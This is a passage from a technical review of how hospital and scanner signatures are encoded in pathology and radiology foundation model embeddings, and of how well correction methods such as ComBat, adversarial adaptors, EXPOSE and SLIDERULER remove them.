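
| Encoder | Hospital accuracy | Hospital AUROC | Disease AUROC |
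|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 78% → 22% | 0.95 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| UNI2-h | 79% → 19% | 0.96 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Virchow | 71% → 18% | 0.91 → 0.49 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| H-optimus-0 | 81% → 34% | 0.97 → 0.67 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% → 48% | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.94 |

The disease AUROC fell by no more than 0.02 for any encoder. The fall in hospital accuracy is harder to interpret, because Zhang does not describe training a new hospital classifier on the adapted embeddings. If the figures come from the classifier the adaptor was trained against, they show that this classifier failed, but a new one might still identify the hospital. With MUSK's embeddings, the hospital AUROC was 0.50 with no variation between folds, which suggests that the classifier had stopped distinguishing between tiles and so gave the adaptor no signal for removing hospital information.

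The hospital clusters largely disappeared in a plot of UNI's adapted embeddings, which offers some independent support. A stricter test would be to freeze the adaptor and train new linear and nonlinear probes on its output.

The study also tested disease classification at the same four hospitals and only on tiles that were easy for CONCH, so it doesn't show whether the adaptor helps at other hospitals or on harder tiles. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a similar adaptor maintained or improved disease classification on data from several centres, particularly out of domain.

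Zhang and colleagues had less success with adversarial training. They applied it to six pathology encoders and tested tumour detectors at hospitals that had supplied no labelled training tiles.

| AUROC at the unfamiliar hospital | Camelyon16 | TCGA lung |
|---|---|---|
| Average without adversarial training | 0.987 | 0.854 |
| Average with adversarial training | 0.982 | 0.848 |
| Encoders that did worse | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

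The lung result is more informative because its classifiers were trained on data from two hospitals, the minimum for adversarial training. Hibou-L improved from 0.841 to 0.855, but H-optimus-1 fell from 0.881 to 0.855. These differences are small, and they don't suggest that hiding which hospital the training data came from helps much at a new hospital. However, Zhang and colleagues may not have tuned this method as carefully as their own.

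### Masking scanner features

Hospital and tissue information are mixed together in an embedding's numbers. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses each embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, from which it can rebuild the original. For an embedding z, a list h and a reconstruction ẑ, the loss is

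L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The second term adds up the absolute values of the numbers in h, so training tends to leave only a few of them non-zero for each image. Ideally, each number then represents one recognisable feature of the image.

The team had 24,588 images of small prostate cancer samples from Hamburg, including aligned pairs of images for 8,141 samples scanned under two protocols, ScanA and ScanB. Four further sets, kept out of training, differed in how the samples were prepared or digitised. The autoencoder turned each 768-number H0-mini embedding into 3,840 features, and the team trained a linear classifier on these to distinguish ScanA from ScanB. They set the features that most strongly indicated ScanB to zero, then trained a classifier on ScanA images to predict relapse within five years.

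| AUROC for relapse | ScanA and ScanB | Four unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| Sparse features, none masked | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features masked | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features masked | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gain on unseen sets is small and required masking 91% of the features. A classifier with only 340 features left is also less likely to overfit, which could explain the gain even if the masked features were unrelated to the scanner. Witte and colleagues' choice of features clearly did better than random masking on a neighbour-based robustness score. The same comparison for relapse prediction would help show whether the gain comes from removing scanner information.

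Masking 256 features worked best on the familiar protocols but left performance on the unseen sets slightly worse than with the original embeddings. A developer without outcomes from a new hospital would therefore not know how many features to mask. On one unseen set, ScanA.thin, switching from the original embeddings to sparse features lowered the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.578, and masking 3,500 features raised it only to 0.586. Features that distinguish two scanning protocols may not include those affected by a change in how the tissue is cut.

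### Calibrating from one slide

Hou and Huang's method, SLIDERULER, estimates the scanner's effect from the slide itself. It learns from slides digitised on several scanners, one of which serves as the reference, but needs only one scan of a new slide.

1. From the paired scans, find up to 16 directions in which the embeddings change most between scanners.
2. Take the other regions of the new slide, nine in the SCORPION test. For each, find the eight most similar regions from the reference scanner, ignoring the scanner directions.
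3. Measure how far each region lies from its matches along the scanner directions, and take the median.
4. Use a map learned from the paired scans to convert this median into the expected shift of the region of interest, and subtract that shift.

On SCORPION, SLIDERULER brought embeddings about as close to the reference scan as subtracting each scanner's average shift did. It did better than subtraction on a scanner left out of training, whose average shift is unknown. For that scanner, SLIDERULER reduced the distance to the reference scan by 26% for Prost40M and 16% for DistillPath, while subtracting the other scanners' average shift reduced it by 15% and 10%.

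Most of this gain doesn't depend on using regions from the slide being corrected. When Hou and Huang took the surrounding regions from a different slide on the same scanner, the method kept over 90% of its improvement. Two simpler corrections learned from paired scans did about as well or better in some settings. One of them, a regularised linear map, gave a shorter distance for Prost40M even on a scanner not used to fit it.

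SLIDERULER also moves embeddings from the reference scanner, which need no correction. A more cautious version reduced this movement by 48 to 84% but left the other scanners' embeddings somewhat farther from the reference. Neither version has diagnostic results from real data. Hou and Huang planned to use benign glands and connective tissue as the comparison regions in prostate biopsies, but at most six patients qualified for training, and the plan required at least ten. In a simulation where the scanner strongly affected grading, a related version cut the share of changed grades from 57% to 16%. This shows that the method can work if scanners affect each tissue as the simulation assumed, but the simulation can't show whether real scanners do.

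### What a new hospital must supply

The methods differ in what they need before a new hospital can use them.

| Method | Needed to develop it | Needed from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat | Hospital labels, preferably with diagnoses | Its name and a batch of images, with diagnoses if its patients differ |
| LEACE | Hospital labels | Only the image to be analysed |
| Adversarial adaptor | Hospital labels and diagnoses | Only the image to be analysed |
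| Class-balanced re-standardisation | A trained classifier | A batch of images from one scanner, preferably more than 32 cells |
| EXPOSE | Aligned images from two scanning protocols | Only the image to be analysed |
| SLIDERULER | Slides scanned on several machines | Other regions of the same slide |

LEACE, adversarial adaptors and EXPOSE are the easiest to install, but they can reliably remove only the kinds of difference present in their training data. Methods that use a batch of the hospital's data can correct for a scanner or stain absent from their training data, provided that they don't treat differences between patients as technical differences. A hospital could reduce that risk by rescanning some of its slides on the reference scanner, but this would not correct differences in fixation, cutting and staining.

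## Scanner and hospital signatures in X-ray, CT and MRI models

Radiology researchers documented hospital shortcuts before foundation models were common. In the two best-known cases, networks were trained to make a single diagnosis from chest X-rays. These cases show how such shortcuts arise, but not how much of the hospital signature current encoders record.

### Two early cases in chest X-rays

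Zech and colleagues described the first case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A convolutional network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

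Another network recognised the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The source helped predict pneumonia because Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data and only 20% of the rest. A rule that uses only the hospital should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86, and the team measured 0.861. The team also resampled the training data to vary the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources. When the rates were equal, performance did not drop noticeably at Indiana. A tenfold difference improved the score on NIH and Mount Sinai images but not on Indiana images.

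A more extreme case is the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, developers often took COVID-19 images from one collection and negative images from another, so source and diagnosis were completely confounded. Detectors trained this way had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes the detectors as relying on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. That may be a slight overstatement, because an AUROC of 0.7 is better than guessing and the detectors may also have learned something about the disease.

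Public X-ray collections can still be told apart. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained DenseNet-161, an older type of network, to distinguish four of them and found strong signatures that were easy to learn. Possible causes include text markers and how each institution scaled image brightness, so a collection's signature may come from file preparation as well as from the X-ray machine. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), a mammography paper, points out that documenting a dataset does not test whether its files reveal the label.

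### Manufacturer and hospital in chest X-ray embeddings

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 18 public models, kept frozen, to embed 20,000 X-rays from the ReXGradient-160K collection. They then trained linear probes on the embeddings to identify the scanner's manufacturer and the institution. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over the 18 models. The last column is for a simplified embedding that describes each X-ray only by its similarity to a set of reference X-rays.

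| | Classes | Always guessing the most common | Full embedding | Simplified embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 15 | 31.9% | 85.7% | 63.1% |
| Institution | 37 | 20.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% |

Only a few of the 18 models were developed for chest X-rays, among them RAD-DINO, which uses the DINOv2 recipe. Most of the others were trained on pathology slides or everyday photographs. The averages suggest that a model's embeddings can encode the manufacturer without any training on X-rays, much as DINOv2-B's embeddings of pathology slides encoded the hospital. They don't show whether RAD-DINO encodes the manufacturer more strongly than, say, UNI.

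The institution was harder to recognise than hospitals usually are in pathology, where linear probes often exceed 90%. The comparison is uneven because the pathology tests included far fewer hospitals. X-ray departments also don't cut or stain tissue, so two with the same equipment may produce very similar images. In Camelyon, Phikon-v2's embeddings of slides from three hospitals with the same scanner model overlapped, which hints that shared equipment makes hospitals harder to tell apart.

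None of this shows that the manufacturer dominates the distances between X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues studied nearest neighbours, but to measure how far two models agree on an X-ray's closest matches. On average, two models shared only 9% of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. On its own, the source dataset explained 48% of the variation in agreement from one X-ray to another, the view 36%, the patient's sex and age 15%, and the medical findings 10%. These figures describe where models agree and don't measure what organises their embeddings.

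Group size also affects the result. Agreement was highest, at 33%, for a collection of children's X-rays that supplied at most 71 of the 2,500 images. If every model grouped those images together but arranged them at random within the group, any two models would still share at least 14% of the neighbours on average.

A comparison with radiologists gives a more practical reason to be cautious about image search. For each of 300 reference X-rays, a radiologist chose which of two other X-rays was clinically more similar. The models' distances matched the radiologist's choice 43 to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and RAD-DINO scored 50%. A second radiologist agreed with the first in 73 of 100 cases, so the task was difficult but not meaningless. The experiment did not vary the scanner, so the cause of the mismatch is unknown.

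### Views, tubes and missing comparisons

The view of a chest X-ray, an acquisition setting, often depends on how ill the patient is. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, in which the beam enters through the back. Those who can't leave their bed usually have an anteroposterior (AP) one, often from a portable machine. A classifier can therefore use the view to predict disease.

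*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) created this shortcut deliberately. It trained classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) and varied the link between effusion and view over ten levels. A generative model then redrew each X-ray as if it had been taken from the other direction. The stronger the link in training, the more often the classifier changed its answer. There was no such trend when the images were altered in ordinary random ways. Adding redrawn images to the training data reduced the reliance on view without making the classifier less accurate. This is weaker evidence than two real X-rays of one patient would be, because a generated image may change more than the view.

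Models can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight foundation models on pneumothorax, air around the lung that doctors often drain through a chest tube. In the test data, 74% of patients with pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 11% of the others, so looking only for a tube would give an AUROC of 0.81. Linear probes on the frozen models scored 0.87 to 0.96, and after analyzing patients with and without tubes, the team concluded that the models used this shortcut. The tube could become part of a site signature if hospitals differ in how early they treat patients or take follow-up X-rays.

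In *From Embeddings to Accuracy* (2025), Li, Merkow and colleagues compared how well six models, including RAD-DINO, CXR-Foundation and MedImageInsight, recognised tubes and several conditions in 8,842 X-rays from Philips, Fujifilm, Kodak and other machines. MedImageInsight did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.938. The team checked whether the model's accuracy differed by sex and age, but not by manufacturer, although the data would have allowed a scanner test.

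### How a CT reconstruction kernel changes texture

A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam the body absorbs from many angles. Software filters each of these projections with a reconstruction kernel, which amplifies fine detail more than broad structures, then spreads the filtered projections back across the slice and adds them up. Without the filter, the image would be blurred. In the simplest case, the kernel amplifies each spatial frequency f in proportion to f, up to a cut-off f_c, and removes everything above it.

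Noise from the limited number of X-ray photons is about equally strong at all frequencies in a projection. The kernel amplifies this noise along with the detail, so the variance of the noise in the finished slice is proportional to

∫₀^{f_c} f² df = f_c³/3.

Doubling the cut-off halves the size of the smallest visible detail but multiplies the noise variance by eight and its standard deviation by 2.8. Real kernels taper gradually, which changes the numbers but not the trade-off. A sharper kernel also changes the texture of the noise from soft blotches to fine grain. Eight times the radiation dose would bring the noise back to its earlier strength, but the grain would still be finer. Two scans can therefore have the same overall noise but different textures, and an encoder might record that difference.

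Hospitals often choose sharper kernels for lungs and bones and smoother ones for soft tissue. Manufacturers use their own names for kernels. *A BEMD-Based Quaternion Filtering Approach Sharp-to-Soft Kernel CT Image Conversion* (2026), for example, used eight Siemens body kernels, from the smooth B26f to the medium-sharp B50f.

### Reconstructing one scan in several ways

A hospital that keeps the raw projections from a CT scan can reconstruct them again with another kernel or slice thickness. Both reconstructions use the same measurements, so the patient, position, dose and any contrast agent are identical. Any difference between the embeddings must come from reconstruction, which makes this a stricter test than scanning a glass slide twice, where focus and alignment can vary.

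*Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features* (2025) applied this design to 81 patients with liver metastases at two American cancer centres. The team reconstructed each scan at several slice thicknesses and strengths of a noise-reducing algorithm. The protocol also included a second scan within 15 seconds of the first, which shows how much a measurement varies when nothing is deliberately changed. The team studied radiomic features rather than embeddings. Radiomic features are formulas that researchers write to describe a tumour's size, shape and texture.

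*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) reports 649 scans of a phantom, an artificial body that can safely be scanned many times to compare scanners. The team used 13 scanners from four manufacturers and five dose levels, with about ten scans for each combination of scanner and dose. They reconstructed every scan with two algorithms and some with a third, which produced 1,378 image series. A developer could run an encoder on all of them and measure how much the embedding changes with the scanner, the dose and the algorithm. Because the phantom has no disease, it can't show whether such a change would affect a diagnosis.

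Ordinary hospital data can seldom separate these effects. *RIQE* (2026) compared hand-designed image statistics between groups of CT scans and measured each difference relative to the effect of a simulated dose reduction. A difference in both manufacturer and kernel had 0.49 times that effect in abdominal scans and 1.28 times that effect in chest scans. But the collection did not include every combination of kernel, slice thickness and body region. If one manufacturer's chest scans also have thinner slices, nobody can tell how much of the 1.28 is due to the kernel. *RIQE* therefore does not attribute any of the differences it measured to a single cause.

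### Evidence on CT models

Direct tests for these signatures in CT embeddings are hard to find, even for the widely used models Merlin, CT-FM and CT Foundation. The closest evidence comes from an image search test in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026), which evaluates the encoder VoxelFM. Every model tested retrieved matching scans at close to chance level. The team suggests that scanner manufacturer, protocol, reconstruction kernel, patient characteristics and body coverage can influence similarity more than the disease does. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the team did not measure any of these influences separately.

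In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. One of them ranked first or second on each of five image-search datasets, with Merlin close behind. This does not contradict the VoxelFM result, because a ranking doesn't show how good the best model is. The evaluation covered 108 tasks and included seven datasets chosen because they differ from the training data. Good scores on such data are reassuring, but they don't show whether the embeddings still contain information about the scanner.

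Tests of single-task detectors show which settings affect accuracy. In *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026), a lung nodule detector found 84.8% of 408 nodules with images reconstructed every 1 millimetre, 82.4% at 3 millimetres and 71.6% at 5 millimetres. At 5 millimetres, sensitivity ranged from 61.9 to 79.5% depending on where the nodule lay relative to the slices. Thick slices average a nodule with the lung around it. A nodule 4 millimetres wide can fill the depth of a 1-millimetre slice but at most 80% of a 5-millimetre one, so it looks fainter in the thicker slice.

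*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested another nodule detector, whose performance stayed fairly flat when the team added noise to imitate a lower dose, but not when the slices became thicker. The added noise averaged zero, so it didn't change a nodule's mean brightness, but real low-dose images can differ in other ways.

Contrast agent had the largest effect. In *BenchX* (2026), the cancer detector MedNeXt found 71.4% of tumours in scans from the venous phase, shortly after the agent is injected, while many models found almost none in scans without contrast. Unfamiliar images only partly explain the missed tumours, because some tumours blend into the organ without the agent. Correcting the embedding could not fully restore information missing from the scan.

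### Site in brain MRI, before any training

Outside pathology, the most detailed evidence comes from brain MRI. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested two SwinUNETR encoders, one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and the other on CT. The test data came from ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two collections of scans from autism studies, with six hospitals from each and no overlap between them.

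Rahbar added two controls that the pathology studies discussed earlier lack. The first was the same network with random weights and no training at all. The second was the scan itself, shrunk to a cube of 12 × 12 × 12 points and given directly to the probe. The score is balanced accuracy corrected for chance,

d = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of categories. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of 96%.

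| Input to the linear probe | Site, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best score for sex, age or diagnosis, ABIDE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on brain scans | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Encoder trained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Shrunken scan, no encoder | 0.95 | not tested | 0.33 |

The site scores come from the encoders' last stage, and the last column gives the highest score at any stage. An untrained network preserved the site signature as well as the pretrained encoders did, and two other untrained designs gave similar results. Pretraining therefore did not create the signature, so a developer can't expect cleaner pretraining data to remove it and would have to train against it or correct the embeddings.

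Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, so these differences between the people at each site explain little of it. But Rahbar prepared the scans very little, without removing the skull, correcting uneven brightness or aligning the heads, because users often feed scans to a frozen model in that state. The shrunken scan could therefore reveal the site through the position of the head or the amount of neck in the picture. More careful preparation might remove part of this signature, but the experiment did not test this.

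The choice of layer also affects how well site and age can be predicted. On ABIDE-I, the site was easiest to recognise at the last stage of the encoder, which developers commonly reuse. Age was easiest to predict in the middle of the encoder, where the probes explained 36 to 43% of its variation, compared with 2 to 13% at the last stage. On ABIDE-II, the site score did not keep rising with depth, so developers have to check which layer is best for each dataset.

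The result on clinical information is less certain. Neither pretrained encoder reliably beat the untrained one at predicting sex, age or diagnosis, but all three did poorly, so the comparison might have missed a real advantage from pretraining. The sites also differ in more than magnetic field strength, so neither dataset isolates its effect.

### Functional MRI and a diagnosis that follows the site

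Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen over time, which indicate brain activity. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested two foundation models for such scans, BrainLM and SwiFT. On ADHD-200, a collection of scans of children and adolescents from nine sites, a logistic regression probe identified the site with 93.9% accuracy from BrainLM's embeddings and 88.6% from SwiFT's. Accuracy for identifying attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was 65.4% with BrainLM and 70.2% with SwiFT.

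According to the published patient counts, always answering "no ADHD" would be correct for 64% of the participants. Two sites contributed no patients with ADHD, and predicting the most common label at each site would be correct for 67%. BrainLM's accuracy is no better than that, and SwiFT's is only slightly better, so these results do not establish whether the probes learned anything about ADHD.

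Tao and colleagues also confounded site and diagnosis completely, taking only controls from one site and only patients from another. Accuracy rose to 100%, from 61% when both sites supplied both groups. This confirms that a probe can use site in place of diagnosis. It does not show which of the two the probe would rely on more, because the test data had the same pairing as the training data. Kömen and colleagues answered that question in their tumour experiment by reversing the pairing.

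One of the sites, Peking University, supplied three batches from scanners with identical hardware and settings, yet the third formed the most distinct group in the embeddings. The participants in that batch were older on average and all male. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, so matching the equipment may not be enough to remove a batch effect.

Standardising a whole study may reduce site effects somewhat. In FBIRN, a schizophrenia study designed to keep its sites similar, site and diagnosis had comparable effects on the distances between SwiFT embeddings. Site had the larger effect in the other two datasets, and in all three when the embeddings came from BrainLM.

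### Scanning the same volunteers at several sites

A travelling-volunteer study sends the same people to every participating site. It plays the role in MRI that rescanned slides play in pathology, and MRI suits the purpose because it involves no ionising radiation. If volunteer v has a measurement y at site i, the usual model is

y_vi = μ + p_v + m_i + noise,

where μ is the overall average, p_v is what is particular to the person and m_i is the effect of the site's equipment and settings. Averaging over the same volunteers at each site cancels p_v, so the remaining difference between two sites is the difference in m.

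Comparing these scans with those of each site's ordinary participants separates the effect of equipment from the effect of recruitment. Suppose a measure of how strongly two brain regions are connected differs by 0.10 between two sites' participants, but by only 0.06 when the same volunteers visit both. Equipment explains 0.06, and the other 0.04 reflects differences in whom the sites recruited. Yamashita and colleagues separated the two effects this way in 2019 with functional MRI. According to Rahbar's summary, each effect was about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders under study. Correcting only for equipment would therefore leave a substantial difference between the sites, and removing the whole difference would also remove some biological differences between the participants.

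Such studies usually have few volunteers, which limits their precision. If measurements of one person vary between visits with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated difference between two sites has a standard error of about 0.02 with nine volunteers, which is large relative to the 0.06 in the example. Measuring that variation requires repeated visits to the same site. The volunteers are also mostly healthy, so the results may not apply to patients who move more in the scanner.

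Yamashita and colleagues analysed measured connections between brain regions. Passing their scans of travelling volunteers through a foundation model would show how much of the site score in ABIDE comes from the scanners. ABIDE has no travelling volunteers, so Rahbar could adjust only for recorded characteristics.

### ComBat on brain embeddings

Brain researchers adopted ComBat long before they worked with embeddings, and adapted it to measures such as cortical thickness. Tao and colleagues applied it to the ADHD-200 embeddings and retrained the probes. The nonlinear probe is a support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries.

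| Accuracy, before → after ComBat | BrainLM | SwiFT |
|---|---|---|
| Site, logistic regression | 93.9% → 27.2% | 88.6% → 31.1% |
| Site, nonlinear probe | 89.9% → 64.0% | 85.1% → 52.2% |
| ADHD, logistic regression | 65.4% → 65.4% | 70.2% → 60.1% |
| ADHD, nonlinear probe | 67.5% → 68.4% | 68.4% → 65.8% |

Always guessing the largest site would be correct for 28% of participants, and logistic regression did hardly better after ComBat. The nonlinear probe still identified the site far more often, probably by using relationships between embedding dimensions, which ComBat leaves unchanged. On ordinary connectivity measurements, the same probe was only 34.7% accurate after ComBat. A developer who checked the corrected embeddings with only a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the site signature was gone.

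Tao and colleagues describe diagnostic accuracy as essentially unaffected, which is true for BrainLM. But SwiFT's accuracy with logistic regression fell by ten percentage points, to below the 64% that always answering "no ADHD" would achieve. The test set had about 230 people, so chance could explain some of the fall. The rest could come from losing real information about ADHD or from losing site information that the classifier had used as a shortcut, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

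In the same study, BrainLM's embeddings explained 28.5% of the variation in local brain activity before ComBat and 11.5% afterwards. For connections between regions, the figure fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. Much of the apparent information about the brain was therefore tied to the site.

Rahbar removed the site signal more cleanly from the structural scans. ComBat lowered the linear site score from 0.94 to 0. Iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear site classifier and deletes the directions it uses, lowered the score to 0.07. Neither method significantly improved the probes' predictions of sex or autism at a site left out of training. ComBat did better for autism, but it had the advantage of using the diagnosis as a covariate.

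Removing the site signature did harm when the task was to outline brain structures. An outlining network attached to the frozen encoder scored 0.84 out of 1 on unfamiliar sites, so the signature had done little visible damage. Deleting the site directions at all five stages of the encoder cut the score to 0.18, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. Scores fell most for deep structures, dropping from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus. Deleting the site directions only at the last stage did no harm. Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry the site also carry anatomy. But the network had been trained on the original features, and retraining it on the corrected ones might recover part of the loss.

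### Tests that radiology still lacks

*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that reporting of cross-hospital and cross-scanner tests was inconsistent. The review excluded preprints, conference papers and pure benchmarks, where much of the work on site signatures appears. Even so, a model's developers are best placed to run such tests, and they often don't. Rahbar notes that the papers introducing the functional MRI models BrainLM and Brain-JEPA do not report how well the models' embeddings predict the site.

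The table compares pathology with the radiology studies described above. A dash means that none of them ran the test on a foundation model's embeddings.

| Test | Pathology | Chest X-ray | CT | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for site or scanner | Dozens of encoders | 18 models, averaged | – | Four pretrained models |
| Same sample or person imaged in several ways | Three main collections | – | – | – |
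| Comparison of site and disease in embedding distances | Several scores | – | – | Two models |
| Diagnosis tied to the site, then reversed | Yes | – | – | – |
| Encoder retrained on matched scans | Yes | – | – | – |
| Untrained network as a control for the site probe | – | – | – | Yes |

For CT and MRI, much of the data needed already exists in phantom scans, repeated reconstructions and travelling-volunteer studies, so the main task is running the encoders on it. Chest X-rays are harder, because X-raying the same patients on several machines would expose them to extra radiation. Researchers could use phantoms, or process one raw detector image with several manufacturers' software. The second approach would isolate the effect of the processing, but not the effects of the detector or the X-ray tube.

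## Telling technical differences from differences between patients

A probe that identifies the hospital may be detecting differences in equipment, in patients or both. The distinction matters because a diagnostic tool's output should depend on tumour stage but not on stain. Few datasets include volunteers who visited several sites, but Yamashita and colleagues' brain study did, and it found that equipment and recruitment both had substantial effects.

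The technical part of a site signature can be defined as whatever would change in the embedding if the same patient went to another hospital. The rest comes from differences between the hospitals' patients.

### How a hospital affects its images

A hospital's laboratory and scanners affect how any tissue looks in an image. Its location, specialities and referrals determine which patients it treats, and those patients' ancestry, age, disease stage and tumour type can affect the tissue itself.

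A patient's condition can also affect how the image is taken. For example, someone too ill to stand gets an AP chest X-ray. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 X-rays and found higher odds of common abnormalities in AP images, even after adjusting for the main recorded characteristics. It attributes this to both imaging effects and differences between the patients. A developer who removes all trace of the view may therefore remove some information about how ill the patient is.

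If each hospital has only one scanner, embeddings and hospital names alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose one number in the embedding averages 0.9 at hospital A and 0.6 at hospital B. A scanner offset of 0.3 would explain the difference. But the scanners could also be identical, if high-grade tumours score 1 point more than low-grade ones and make up 30 percentage points more of A's cases. In general,

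z̄_A − z̄_B = (t_A − t_B) + b(p_A − p_B),

where z̄ is a hospital's average, t its technical shift, p its share of high-grade tumours and b the effect of grade. The embeddings give only the left side. More slides from the same hospitals would measure it more precisely without separating the two terms on the right.

If a pathologist grades every tumour, the developer can count p, estimate b by comparing grades within each hospital, and calculate the technical difference. But this calculation attributes any unrecorded difference between the patients to the equipment.

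The probe's accuracy also helps distinguish technical differences from differences between patients. If two hospitals supply equal numbers of tiles, no probe can exceed an accuracy of (1 + D)/2, where D measures how much the hospitals' tiles differ, from 0 if they look the same overall to 1 if no tile from one could have come from the other. Suppose 60% of A's tumours and 20% of B's are high grade, and nothing else differs. D is then 0.4, and the best possible accuracy is 70%. For differences between patients alone to produce an accuracy of 99%, D would have to be at least 0.98, so the two hospitals' tissue would have almost nothing in common.

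That is implausible for two Dutch hospitals treating the same cancer, so the near-perfect linear probes on Camelyon16 must rely heavily on technical differences. An accuracy of 70 or 80% would be much harder to interpret.

### Predicting ancestry from breast cancer slides

Howard and colleagues faced this problem when they trained their network to predict patients' genetic ancestry from TCGA slides. Hospitals serve different areas, so ancestry varies greatly between TCGA's sites. But ancestry could also be partly visible in the tissue. Breast cancers in African American women are more often high grade and more often triple-negative, meaning they lack the three receptors that guide treatment.

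The team compared standard cross-validation with preserved-site cross-validation, in which no hospital supplies both training and test slides.

| Cancer | Patients | AUROC for ancestry, standard | AUROC for ancestry, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 905 | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung, squamous cell | 422 | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colorectal | 483 | 0.883 | 0.795 |

For breast and squamous cell lung cancer, the network did no better than guessing on images from hospitals that were not in its training data. Stain normalization did not prevent the steep drop in performance for breast cancer.

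In a second test, the team examined errors at the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry (17 of the 20 tested). A network that associated Chicago's stain with African ancestry should misclassify the three patients of European ancestry. Such errors were significantly more common under standard cross-validation than when sites were kept apart. The significance test treated 2,206 tiles as independent, which makes the evidence from three patients look stronger than it is. Still, the errors went in the predicted direction and are consistent with the fall in AUROC.

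Together, the results show that most of the network's apparent ability to predict ancestry in breast cancer depended on having seen slides from the same hospital. They don't show that breast tissue contains no information about ancestry. Keeping the training and test hospitals separate prevents a shortcut from raising the test score, but the network can still learn one because patients' ancestry differs between the training hospitals. It can learn to recognise those hospitals' stains and ignore a weaker signal in the tissue. It would then score about 0.5 at a new hospital, even if the tissue signal was present there.

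The tissue signal may also be small. Suppose 30% of tumours in patients of African ancestry are triple-negative, compared with 15% in other patients. A network that recognised every triple-negative tumour and used nothing else would have an AUROC of only 0.575 for ancestry. Howard and colleagues' network could still predict oestrogen and progesterone receptor status when sites were kept apart, so it could detect some of the relevant biology.

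The colorectal result does not prove a biological signal either. Fewer hospitals contributed, and if hospitals with similar patients also use similar equipment, a technical shortcut could still work at an unfamiliar hospital. Patients also differed more between hospitals than they did for the other cancers. Clinical characteristics alone identified the hospital with an AUROC of 0.781, the highest of the six cancers.

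Howard and colleagues suggest studying characteristics such as ancestry within one hospital, or in collections that a single centre has stained and scanned. A network trained on one hospital's slides couldn't use differences between hospitals. If it still predicted ancestry for new patients from that hospital, the signal would more likely come from the tissue.

### Race and acquisition settings in chest X-rays

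Radiologists generally cannot recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks can. The networks predicted self-reported race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals outside the training data. The paper treats self-reported race as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry.

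The team looked for patient characteristics that might explain this. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

Differences between machines didn't explain the result either, since the networks did about as well when trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital location. Gichoya and colleagues add that in two of their collections, all patients were imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That may not hold, because one hospital can X-ray some patients standing and others in bed.

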